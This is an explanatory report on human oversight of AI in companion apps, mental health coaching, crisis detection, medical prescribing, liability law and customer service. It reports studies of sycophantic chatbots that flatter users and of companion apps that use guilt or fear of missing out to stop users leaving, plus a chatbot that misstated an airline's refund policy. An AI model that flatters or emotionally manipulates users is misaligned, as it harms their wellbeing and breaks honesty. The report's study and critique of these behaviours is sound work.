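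Flattering AI may also make people slightly less satisfied with the time they spend with others. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans either to use no AI or to discuss personal problems every other day for three weeks with a flattering, neutral or challenging one. People with the flattering AI spent as much time with others as before, but rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral AI, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations.

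In a separate experiment, however, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the flattering one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. A company that trains its AI on what users prefer in a single conversation will tend to make it warm and flattering, regardless of how these traits affect people over a month.

The way some companion apps respond to goodbyes is harder to explain innocently. In an audit of six apps, described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, five used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave. Their messages appealed to guilt or fear of missing out, or described physically holding the user back. These tactics kept people chatting longer. Time spent in the app is therefore a poor measure of benefit, because a user may stay out of guilt and not because she values its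 company.

Reminding users that a companion is an AI answers the philosophers' charge of deception better than it prevents attachment. Participants in the British trial knew they were talking to software, but 44% still chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it at the end. A reminder may even hurt. A participant quoted in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), who already knew she was talking to an AI, wrote, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI", because there seemed to be nobody else.

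### When a user is in danger

Adam Raine died by suicide at 16. His parents blame ChatGPT and are pressing for stronger protections in California, according to CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*. In a lawsuit filed in August 2025, they allege that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be true if the system detected the danger and kept urging him to seek help, but never brought in a person.

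Other families have also sued. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that Juliana, a Colorado girl, began using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado and other states, so no court will decide in those cases whether a chatbot caused a death.

Grow Therapy's coach shows how a person can become involved. Scult and colleagues, several of whom work for the company, describe what happens:

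1. While the coach prepares its reply, a second language model reads the client's message for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, violence at home or a medical emergency.
2. If the concern is mild, the coach asks whether the client is safe and suggests people to contact. If it is serious, the software pauses the conversation.
3. The screen shows crisis services, including the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, where a person answers.
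4. The client's therapist gets an alert, can read the conversation and decides whether to turn the coach back on.
5. Clinicians at the company review the event later. They also read conversations that software rated poorly, unusually long ones and a random sample of the rest.

This is oversight with a human on the loop, and it works only if the client already has a therapist. Even then, the therapist may not see an alert sent at two in the morning until she next looks at her screen, and in the meantime the client can reach a person only by calling one.

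Over ten months and about 350,000 conversations, the reviewers found that the coach was too agreeable and that the safety software was too sensitive, sending people with symptoms of panic to crisis services. The company raised the software's threshold and reports fewer false alarms with no drop in detection, though it gives no figures. *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, a study of a mental health chatbot in Berlin, doesn't calculate how many crises the software missed or how often it raised a false alarm, although the researchers read transcripts twice a week.

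Those rates matter because crises are rare. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Take an app with a million weekly users, 1,500 of them in that kind of danger. A sensitive detector might catch 90% of them and wrongly flag 1% of everyone else. A stricter one might catch 70% and wrongly flag 0.1%. If a person spends five minutes on each alert, the weekly results are:

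| Detector | Crises caught | Crises missed | False alarms | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 945 |
| Strict | 1,050 | 450 | 999 | 171 |

The sensitive detector catches 300 more people in danger, but nearly nine in ten of its alerts are false. It also needs about 24 full-time reviewers instead of four or five. Tired reviewers might dismiss real alerts along with the false ones and so miss some of those 300 people.

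A company can set a different threshold for each response to signs of danger. Showing a hotline number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, so software can do that at the first hint of danger. Pausing the conversation unnecessarily is worse, because it may cut off someone who was only having a panic attack. A mistaken call to the police or a parent can do lasting damage, so a trained person should review the conversation first. OpenAI adopted roughly this approach for teenagers in September 2025. If a parent has linked accounts with a teenager and the software detects possible acute distress, a small team reviews the case before the company alerts the parent.

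Unlike a hotline, a parent can sit with a teenager all night. But some teenagers are in distress because of a parent, and an alert could expose a secret or put the teenager in danger. Letting users name a trusted contact in advance avoids part of this problem, but it doesn't help those with nobody to name, who are likely to be among the loneliest.

Each step that brings in a person also reduces the user's privacy. Displaying a hotline number reveals nothing about the user, but human review lets a stranger read the conversation, and an alert informs somebody the user knows. Jacobson thinks people felt comfortable with Therabot because it wouldn't judge them. If users expect a person to read what they write, some will stop mentioning suicide, and the software can't detect what they don't type. Users can also switch to another app. If a therapist turns off Grow Therapy's coach for a client,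 the client can open a general chatbot the same evening, with no therapist to receive an alert. Scult and colleagues think their clients mostly see the benefits of a supervised tool.

It is probably safest to tell most adults at the start exactly what would lead a person to read their messages and whom that person might contact. Some would then say less, but if they aren't told, they would find out during a crisis, when they most need to trust whoever is trying to help.

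### What the law requires

Twelve American states have passed laws on companion chatbots. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, report that the laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force and the other nine take effect in 2027. All 12 require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI, and to have a protocol for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to crisis services.

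New York's AI companion law took effect in November 2025. It requires a reminder, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours, that the user is talking to an AI. California's law, in effect since January 2026, requires a reminder every three hours for users the company knows are minors, with a suggestion to take a break. It also lets injured users sue. New York and Rhode Island have no extra protections for minors. The other states with such laws do, and these protections typically cover sexual content, manipulation and parental controls.

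Under these common requirements, no person has to join the conversation. A company can apparently comply by using software that detects the danger and displays a crisis line number, so a person gets involved only if the user calls. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require more when someone shows repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon's law requires companies to draw on clinical expertise to decide what the AI does if the user keeps talking about suicide after seeing the number.

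The laws are also weak in their coverage. Most apply only to bots that seem human and keep up a relationship over time, though five states cover any bot that simulates human conversation. McQue reports that technology companies are trying to exempt some key products from such rules. Since most people who confide in AI use a general assistant, an exemption for assistants could matter more than any requirement the laws place on companion bots.

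In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues against blanket bans and age checks. She says they didn't work for social media and would cut children off from useful tools. She prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, and warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce a confusing patchwork of laws. Parental controls respect families, but they work best when parents have time and know which apps their children use. Children whose parents lack that time and knowledge depend more on what the company does by default.

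State laws on AI therapy require a much larger human role. Tobey and colleagues count at least eight states with laws about mental health bots, including Illinois, Nevada and Utah. Illinois's law, in force since August 2025, bars AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions by itself, and a licensed professional must approve any treatment plan that AI drafts. This would keep reckless products from posing as therapists, but it would also seem to stop Therabot from treating anyone in Illinois on its own, although Therabot has better evidence behind it than most of its rivals.

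Much then depends on what counts as therapy. Grow Therapy instructs its AI to act as a coach and presents its exercises as practice between sessions. ChatGPT isn't presented as a therapist, and someone in Illinois who can't get an appointment can still describe her depression to it every night. A ban on AI therapy may therefore move people from products with clinical supervision to products without it.

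China's internet regulator has proposed the most direct human role. Its December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI services would require a person to take over the conversation when a user explicitly threatens suicide or self-harm, and would require the company to contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft also requires a reminder after two hours of continuous use and bans services from obstructing users who want to leave, which would outlaw the manipulative goodbyes. A human takeover addresses the complaint of Adam Raine's parents better than a hotline number does, but it creates a lot of work for the company and leaves users very little privacy. With the sensitive detector in the example, people would interrupt more than 11,000 conversations a week, most of them by mistake.

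### What users owe the AI

People also disagree about how users should treat AI. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, Business Standard reported. The ban took effect in November and applies only in extreme cases, so users may still lose their temper, write dark fiction or do research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AIs aren't conscious and don't suffer. According to TechSpot, he also thinks that telling models in training that their welfare matters will make them very hard to control.

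Users' impressions can't settle whether AI is conscious. In the British trial, four weeks with a warm model raised people's belief that AI is conscious by about 5 points out of 100, while a single conversation had no clear effect. The warm and cold versions were the same model with a different manner, so companies can change what the public believes about AI's inner life by changing its tone. A user can support Anthropic's ban without believing that AI is conscious. If looking after someone teaches patience, as Vallor argues, then hours of cruelty to an AI may also shape the user's character.

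## Who answers for harm, and when supervision may be loosened

The settlements by Character.AI and Google do not establish who is at fault when a chatbot harms someone. Medicine has older rules for assigning fault, and they apply differently depending on whether a person approved the AI's recommendation.

### One wrong dose

Suppose a 78-year-old man is in an American hospital with a blood clot in his leg. The hospital's software recommends enoxaparin, a blood thinner, at a common treatment dose of one injection every 12 hours. His kidneys are failing, so he should get one every 24 hours. His doctor approves the recommendation, and the patient bleeds badly from the stomach.

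To win a malpractice claim against the doctor, the patient has to prove that she owed him care, that she fell below the standard of a competent doctor, that this caused his injury, and that he suffered harm. Lawyers mostly argue about the second and third points. To prove the second, he will usually need another doctor to testify that a competent doctor would have looked at his kidney tests. His doctor can reply that the software had always adjusted for kidney function before and that everyone on the ward relied on it. That is evidence of what competent doctors do, but it doesn't transfer her duty to the software.

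Causation is harder to prove, because people on the correct dose bleed too. Suppose 2 in 100 patients like him bleed on the right dose and 5 in 100 on the wrong one. The error then accounts for three of every five bleeds on the wrong dose, so it probably caused his, which is enough in a civil case. If the figures were 2 and 3, the error would account for one bleed in three, and he could lose even if everyone agreed the dose was wrong.

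If the hospital employs the doctor, it is liable for her negligence and he can sue it, though many American doctors are contractors, which complicates this. He can also argue that the hospital itself was careless, for example because it never connected the software to the laboratory results or because it gave the doctor only 15 seconds for each recommendation. To show this, he needs the hospital's internal records and an expert on what a careful hospital would have done.

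The developer is the hardest party to sue. The patient can allege that the software is a defective product, but American courts disagree about whether software is a product. If it is, he will often have to show that a safer design was feasible, such as one that recommends no dose without a kidney result. The developer may answer that it warned doctors to check kidney function. Under the "learned intermediary" rule, the maker of a drug or medical device usually meets its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. The developer can also argue that the doctor approved the dose. Her approval was supposed to protect the patient, but it also helps the developer's defense, much as the operator in a moral crumple zone protects a technology's reputation by taking the blame.

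Having a doctor in the loop can also exempt software from regulation. In *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4*, Price (2024), a law professor, explains that Congress excluded software from the Food and Drug Administration's control if it only informs clinicians and lets them evaluate its recommendations. Under the agency's 2022 guidance, software did not qualify if it was meant for urgent decisions or offered a single recommendation, because people would tend to defer to it. Price objects that the exemption assumes clinicians have the time, training and inclination to evaluate the advice, when real clinicians are pressed for time and burned out. A developer can therefore avoid regulation because a doctor is expected to check the software's advice, and then blame her if a patient is injured, even though she may have had no time to check it.

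### If nobody approved the dose

If the software orders the injections itself, the patient has to sue the companies that built or used it, because software isn't a legal person and owns nothing. His case is easier in some ways, since the developer can't argue that a doctor had the warning and approved the dose anyway. Software that acts without a clinician also doesn't fit the exemption that Price describes, so the federal regulator could have authority over it, though the regulator may choose not to use that authority, as in Utah's renewal pilot.

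But it is less clear what counts as fault. A court could hold the AI to the standard of a competent doctor, who would have read the kidney result and changed the dose, and the patient would win. Or it could ask whether the company tested and monitored the software with reasonable care. If the company did, and its software makes fewer dosing errors than doctors do, the patient might get nothing for his injury.

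A third possibility is strict liability, under which the company pays for injuries from its software's errors no matter how careful it was. This seems the fairest rule for autonomous AI. If the software is safer than doctors, the company will have fewer injuries to pay for, and it can spread the cost over every patient who benefits. The patient would still have to show that the dose was wrong and that it hurt him.

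According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every prescription in Utah's pilots goes out under the license of a physician, the "prescriber of record", even in the later stages, when no doctor sees it first. An injured patient can therefore sue that physician, but because she made no decision about him, he would probably have to show that she approved a careless protocol or supervised it carelessly. Holding her responsible is fair if she can change the protocol or stop the service. But if the company only needs her license, she is in a worse position than a nurse with 15 seconds to check each recommendation, because the nurse at least sees the patient's file before the drug goes out.

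The office also requires companies to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI, or to insure themselves, before they enroll a patient. A start-up's self-insurance is a weak guarantee, because a patient who wins a claim can collect only what the company has left. Companies also may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms. This seems to conflict with the cap on damages that Jaiswal and colleagues found in Doctronic's terms, unless the company has since changed them.

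### Air Canada's chatbot

At least one company has tried to avoid responsibility for what its software told a customer. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to a page that ruled out such refunds, and the airline refused to pay.

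Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it appears on a fixed page or comes from a chatbot, and that a customer has no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

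The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it rests on the ordinary principle that a company is responsible for what it tells customers, even when it uses software to do so. That principle alone wouldn't win the case of the wrong dose. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and a patient might have to prove the same about a hospital or developer. He would also have to prove that the dose caused the bleeding, which takes much more evidence than showing that someone overpaid for a flight.

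### Could malpractice law push doctors out of diagnosis?

Malpractice law might also change who makes the diagnosis in the first place. In a 2019 article in the *Arizona Law Review*, Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, argue that it could push doctors out. Their argument has four steps:

1. Once machines are demonstrably better than doctors at some kind of diagnosis, a hospital that doesn't use them falls below the standard of care and is liable when things go wrong.
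2. A doctor who overrides such a machine takes a "terrible malpractice risk", so she stops overriding it.
3. Hospitals then have little reason to pay for her judgment. Demand for doctors in that specialty shrinks, and so do the opportunities to train new ones.
4. Machines increasingly learn from cases that machines diagnosed. If they consistently get one set of symptoms wrong, nobody produces the data that would correct them.

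Froomkin and his co-authors call the result a "diagnostic monoculture". They note that price could lead hospitals to the same place without any lawsuits.

The first step may take longer than the article suggests. Courts in many American states judge a doctor largely by what other doctors customarily do, so a doctor who ignores a better machine is fairly safe from liability until most of her colleagues use it. The second step is convincing. It describes the thyroid doctor whose record shows that she dismissed a warning, and her position gets worse as the machine improves.

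The fourth step depends on whether the correct answer becomes known independently of the AI. A cancer that a mammography AI misses may appear as a lump a year later, and a biopsy will identify it, giving the AI a result it can learn from. The danger is greater for complaints that get better on their own or never get a firm diagnosis, because the data won't show that the AI was wrong.

Froomkin and colleagues propose changing the standard of care to require a doctor's meaningful participation in diagnosis. They admit that this would be expensive, since hospitals would pay for both the machine and the doctor, and that it sets society's interest in keeping human judgment against the patient's interest in the best diagnosis. The experiments on human review suggest that if the AI is better than the doctor, the doctor's participation may make a patient's diagnosis slightly worse. It seems wrong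 to impose that on every patient for the sake of future data.

The article also considers a control group, in which a hospital's doctors would diagnose a random share of cases before seeing the AI's answer, then compare the two and treat the patient using both. This would produce independent data and keep doctors in practice at a fraction of the cost. The doctors would need protection from lawsuits when their first answer was wrong.

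### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union has written human oversight into law. Article 14 of its AI Act applies to companies that develop "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many medical tools. They must design a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, to a degree that fits its risks, its autonomy and the setting. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

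- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it safely.

The article doesn't require a person to approve each output, except that two people must normally confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. A hospital could therefore comply by keeping a human on the loop, if the risk allowed it.

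Article 26 applies to "deployers", the organizations that use these systems. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) describe what it requires of hospitals in *The EU AI Act*. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also follow the developer's instructions, check that their input data is representative, monitor the system and keep its logs. A breach can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. These requirements don't mention time, although a nurse with 15 seconds per recommendation could argue that she lacks "necessary support".

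None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before they were due to take effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include software that sorts emergency patients by urgency;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, among which National Law Review lists medical devices.

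The software that recommended the wrong dose would probably count as a medical device, so a European hospital has until August 2028 to meet the EU AI Act's requirements for it. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out that this deadline applies to deployers as well as developers.

The delay came about because the technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one had come out by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Hospitals weren't ready either. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt prepared.

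### Suing a software company in Europe

Fines under the AI Act don't compensate the patient. For that, the EU has revised its Product Liability Directive, and the new rules cover products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive settles the question that divides American courts by defining software as a product, including AI and software that runs on a company's own servers. (Free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt.)

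Liability is strict, so the patient has to prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but not that the developer was careless. Harm includes medically recognized psychological damage, which could matter for AI companions. After the sale, the developer is still responsible for updates it controls and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.

The directive also makes it easier for the patient to prove a claim. If the patient presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both when technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the patient has shown that they are likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

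Another provision may matter most to the man who bled, because under it a developer's liability to the patient isn't reduced when someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. If the software was defective, he could recover the whole loss from the developer even though a doctor approved the dose. The developer could then try to recover part of that money from the hospital without involving him.

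He would still have to deal with the meaning of "defective". A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and they are not entitled to expect software that never errs. Ignoring a kidney result in the chart looks like a defect, but a wrong answer in a case that most specialists would have got wrong may not be one, even if it did the same damage.

The two laws also take effect at different times. Under the directive, a court presumes a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems would be an obvious example, but until they apply, a patient has to rely on older rules, such as those for medical devices.

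### Loosening supervision by stages

Utah loosens supervision of an AI step by step as it performs well. The newest example is Nolla Derm, an acne app from Nolla Health that began a one-year pilot in October 2026. The app scans an adult's face from five angles, asks about medical history and can start a new prescription, which Doctronic's AI may not do. It may prescribe only creams and gels for mild to moderate acne. Patients who have severe acne or are pregnant go to a doctor or can't use the app.

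ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages of physician review for an app that prescribes medication. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. For patients 101 to 500, the app prescribes directly and a physician reviews all cases afterward, at least once a week. After that, a physician checks a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involved a side effect or that the app escalated. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

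A pilot can also move back to an earlier stage. The state office says a severe adverse event or critical failure in a pilot of this kind triggers an immediate return to full human review. This may be the design's best feature, because without it the company would have little to lose after reaching the final stage.

Doctronic's pilot has similar stages, and the state has already tightened one of them. The AI could originally advance after 250 renewals in total, but now each group of medicines must reach 250 separately. The state also took butalbital (a sedative in some headache pills) and flecainide (a treatment for irregular heartbeats) off the list.

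The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the pilot in an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members and called for its immediate suspension. The state refused because a physician still approved every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That is a good reason not to suspend the first stage, but it doesn't justify moving to the second. The state has since arranged regular meetings with a working group of the board and plans to send new proposals to outside evaluators.

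The early safety record offers only limited reassurance. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the incidents so far posed between no risk and "minor-to-moderate" risk to patients. These ratings come from comparing the AI's decisions with those of supervising clinicians, so they can't show how patients would have fared if nobody had checked.

### What 50 clean checks can detect

Suppose Nolla's app writes 500 prescriptions in a month. A physician checks a random 50 and finds no errors. How high could the app's error rate still be?

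If it makes errors at a rate *p*, the chance that 50 random checks find none is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. At an error rate of 1%, that chance is about 61%, so a clean sample is just what one would expect. At 5.8%, it is 5%, the usual cutoff for calling a result implausible. A clean sample of 50 therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only error rates above about 6%. For larger samples, dividing three by the number of checks gives nearly the same answer:

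| Checks without an error | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The table shows why Utah was right to change Doctronic's rule. If 250 error-free renewals were spread evenly over ten groups of medicines, each group would have only 25, and an error rate as high as 11% would still be plausible in any one group. With 250 in each group, the highest plausible rate falls to 1.2%.

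It also shows that sample sizes should not be set as a percentage. Ten percent of 100 prescriptions is ten checks, which reveal almost nothing, while ten percent of 30,000 is 3,000 checks, probably more than anyone needs for acne cream. A regulator should instead work out the number of checks from the error rate that patients can tolerate. A 6% error rate might be acceptable if the worst result is sore skin, but it would be reckless for a drug like flecainide.

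These figures assume that the physician recognizes every error she sees. If she catches only 40% of them, like the reviewer in the earlier example, 50 clean checks are consistent with an error rate of up to 14.5%. She also has only the information that was entered in the app, so she won't learn of a pregnancy that the patient didn't mention.

Results from several months can be combined only if the software has not changed. Sampling is better at detecting a large rise in errors than at proving that a system is safe. If an update raised the error rate to 5%, a sample of 50 would have a 92% chance of including at least one error, but by then about 25 of that month's 500 patients would have had a wrong prescription.

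The proof has to come from the earlier stages, where a physician looks at every case. If she found no errors in all 500, the true error rate could plausibly be no higher than 0.6%. But Nolla's target of 95% agreement is much looser. An app that physicians agree with only 92% of the time would still have about an 18% chance of meeting it in a batch of 100. That target is probably good enough for low-risk creams, even though agreement doesn't prove accuracy. A pilot with more dangerous drugs would need a stricter target and more cases at each stage.

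### A license for AI

Doctors also gain independence in stages, through exams, supervised practice and finally a license. In *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026), Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, is quoted as thinking Utah has in effect given "something that is not human a medical license". He doesn't necessarily oppose this, but wants standards as rigorous as those for doctors. The state denies having licensed anyone, since each agreement covers one company, one product and one set of tasks for a limited time. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by lawyers at the firm Dinsmore, still lists as a chief legal concern that the software makes clinical judgments reserved for licensed professionals.

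Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel disagree about whether doctors improve on AI, but in May 2026 they joined Bergman in a proposal for licensing it. In an August discussion paper, the Food and Drug Administration considered assessing medical devices based on generative AI much as physicians are evaluated, according to Axios. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state lawmakers, has a model law, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, that includes an "Advisory Board of Autonomous Clinical Practice". The act's definition excludes software that only advises a clinician who keeps independent responsibility for the decision.

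A license would have advantages over a series of private agreements. It could set the same exam for every company, define what the AI may treat, and give patients one place to complain. It might also work across state lines, which Utah's agreements don't. Lawyers at Quarles note in *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* that the pilot already raises questions for pharmacies that operate in several states.

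AI differs from doctors in two ways that matter for licensing. First, it can change much faster than a doctor, because a company can replace its model overnight. A license would therefore have to cover a particular version, with new tests after any substantial change. Second, medical exams test a sample of a doctor's knowledge, on the assumption that someone who can answer the hard questions can also handle the easy ones. That assumption isn't reliable for AI, so AI needs broader testing, and supervised work with real patients should probably count for more than the exam.

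The word "license" could also mislead people. A patient might assume that a licensed AI can be struck off and ruined like a doctor, when the consequences would fall on the company. It would be clearer to license the company to offer a named service, with conditions on the software it uses.

### Is a company enough?

People have traditionally been held accountable for harm, and the AMA and its allies want to keep it that way. But a company can do much of what accountability requires better than a person can. It has more money than a nurse, can buy more insurance and can fix the software for everyone. It also holds the logs of what the software received and recommended, while the doctor who approved the output may not know why it was wrong.

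But companies have reasons not to do these things. They can settle in private, so no court explains what happened. They can also send patients to arbitration or go bankrupt. Holding a company responsible is enough only if the law makes it carry insurance, open its records after a serious injury, and accept a regulator's power to stop the service. Utah has parts of all three. Under its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic must report every harm to users and every resulting lawsuit within 30 days of the pilot's end. The EU's new directive provides for court-ordered disclosure, which an American patient would have to fight for.

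Those rules would not be enough if no individual were responsible for harm. A company can treat damages as a cost of doing business, and each manager can blame another. An individual who could lose her career has a reason to refuse an unsafe use of AI before anyone is hurt. Some injured people also want a person to face them and explain, which a payment doesn't provide.

The person who answers for harm doesn't have to approve every output. European medicine makers already have a model for this. Each must employ a "qualified person", who certifies every batch of a drug before it goes on sale and can be suspended if she neglects her duties. She answers for the tests and for the decision to release the batch, and has the authority to hold it back, but she doesn't have to inspect every tablet.

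The equivalent for AI would be a named clinician who certifies each version of the software and each reduction in supervision. She would need access to the error reports, enough staff to investigate them, and the power to return the service to full review without the sales department's approval. Utah's prescriber of record could become that person if the state required companies to give her those powers. Her name would then be on the decision to stop checking every prescription, which she could control, as well as on thousands of prescriptions she never saw.

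## Customer service, and who can afford to reach a person

Customers chasing a lost parcel want the problem fixed, and some want to talk to a person about it, but few care who certified the software. Companies that run customer service already decide thousands of times a day which cases an AI may finish and which are worth a person's time.

### How an AI service line works

Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank with more than 100 million customers, has an AI agent for people asking where their new card is. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent looks up the customer's address and tracking data and compares the delivery with the expected date. The agent then asks questions that depend on the address, such as whether the building has a concierge. If the card doesn't turn up, the agent can order another.

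The agent hands the conversation to staff when a request falls outside its routines, it can't retrieve the data it needs, or its confidence in an answer is low. The staff member gets the whole conversation, so the customer doesn't have to start again. Gupta and colleagues call this a human-in-the-loop design, but until the handoff the agent works autonomously, and nobody approves its replies before the customer reads them.

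Gupta and colleagues, who all worked at the bank, tested five such agents on live customers. They measured satisfaction by how likely customers said they were to recommend the service. The card-delivery agent scored 37 points higher than an early version that could only search help pages or transfer the customer, but 10 points lower than expert staff. The gap with expert staff was about 1 point for managing cards but almost 24 points for overdue debts, where customers may be frightened as well as confused.

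Gupta and colleagues point out that a company can raise its AI's satisfaction score by transferring more of the difficult customers to staff. The score therefore means little without the share of cases that the AI kept. If staff mostly see customers the AI couldn't help, their score comes from harder cases, and the gap between their score and the AI's understates how much better they are.

### When should the AI hand over?

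Let *p* be the chance that the AI fails to resolve a case and *q* the chance that a person fails. *L* is the loss from a failure, and *k* is the extra cost of using a person. If the AI keeps the case, the expected loss is *pL*. If a person takes it, the expected loss is *qL*, plus the extra cost *k*. Handing over is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *qL* + *k*, or

(*p* − *q*)*L* > *k*

Datbot, a company that sells chatbots, says a contact costs about $0.50 with an AI and $6 with a person, so $6 is a reasonable round figure for *k*. If a customer stands to lose $100, a person has to reduce the chance of failure by at least 6 percentage points to justify the $6. So if staff fail in 4% of such cases, the AI should hand over when its own chance of failure is above 10%.

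That is the right rule if one party bears all the costs. In practice the company pays the $6, while the customer bears much of the $100. A company that counts only its own costs will replace *L* with the part of the loss that it bears, and its threshold rises quickly:

| Share of the $100 loss that the company bears | It hands over when the AI's chance of failure is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
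| 50% | 16% |
| 25% | 28% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 5% | never |

Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of failing each of 1,000 customers. Using staff instead would cost an extra $6,000 and prevent 160 failures, avoiding $16,000 in losses. But a company that bears a quarter of those losses would save only $4,000, less than the extra cost, so it leaves all 1,000 customers with the AI.

Companies bear more of the loss when unhappy customers can leave than when customers have a two-year contract or only one supplier. Rulings like the one against Air Canada make the company bear some of the loss, but only when customers sue. If one wronged customer in 20 sues, the company bears about 5% of the loss, unless the others leave.

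The rule also needs a good estimate of *p*. An AI that wrongly rates its chance of failure at 5% will keep a case it should hand over, even if the company means well. The customer may know better, because she can see that the AI's last answer didn't address her question.

### Evidence from working service lines

In the best-known study of AI in customer service, the AI suggested replies and human agents decided what to send. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 support agents at a business software company that introduced the tool from late 2020 through 2021. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, reports that productivity rose 15% on average and up to 30% among less experienced agents. Customers also treated the agents better, according to Sherwood News. But the tool used GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.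 It also can't show what happens when AI talks to customers directly.

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, ran a randomized trial of human-supervised AI customer service in August 2024. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report on 647 service workers and 680,676 chats in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. About half the workers supervised an AI agent that answered standard questions. They could take over from it at any point, and they still handled the other questions themselves. The rest had no AI agent.

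On the standard questions, chats were about a sixth shorter with the AI, and customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem. But their ratings fell by 0.41 on a five-point scale. Monitoring software or the workers themselves moved nearly two-thirds of the AI's chats to a person, which newer models could probably reduce. Wang and colleagues compared each kind of chat with similar ones that a person had handled from the start:

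| What happened | Share of AI chats | Change in repeat contacts | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI finished alone | 35% | None clear | −0.86 |
| Software handed over a technical problem | 44% | None clear | None clear |
| A worker chose to take over | 12% | −3 points (may be chance) | −0.52 |
| Software handed over an upset customer | 9% | +6 points | −0.93 |

Chats that the AI finished alone took about half as long as those with a person. (Wang and colleagues report a 64.6% fall, but that is a difference in logarithms, equivalent to a fall of about 48%.) These customers didn't contact the company again more often, but they gave much lower ratings, perhaps because they disliked the AI's manner. A company that counts only repeat contacts would see no reason to involve a person.

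When workers took over chats from the AI, they handled technical problems well but emotional ones badly. They sent upset customers fewer messages and offered them fewer solutions than other customers, though they expressed about as much empathy. Wang and colleagues think the workers had given up on customers who seemed impossible to win back. Pay may also have contributed, because workers earned a quality bonus on the chats they handled themselves, but the company appears to have paid only by volume for the standard questions.

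The result for upset customers probably exaggerates the harm. The software picked these customers because they were upset, while the matched customers were similar in other respects but not necessarily upset. Some of the upset customers might have given a low rating to a person too. Only 17% of chats received a rating.

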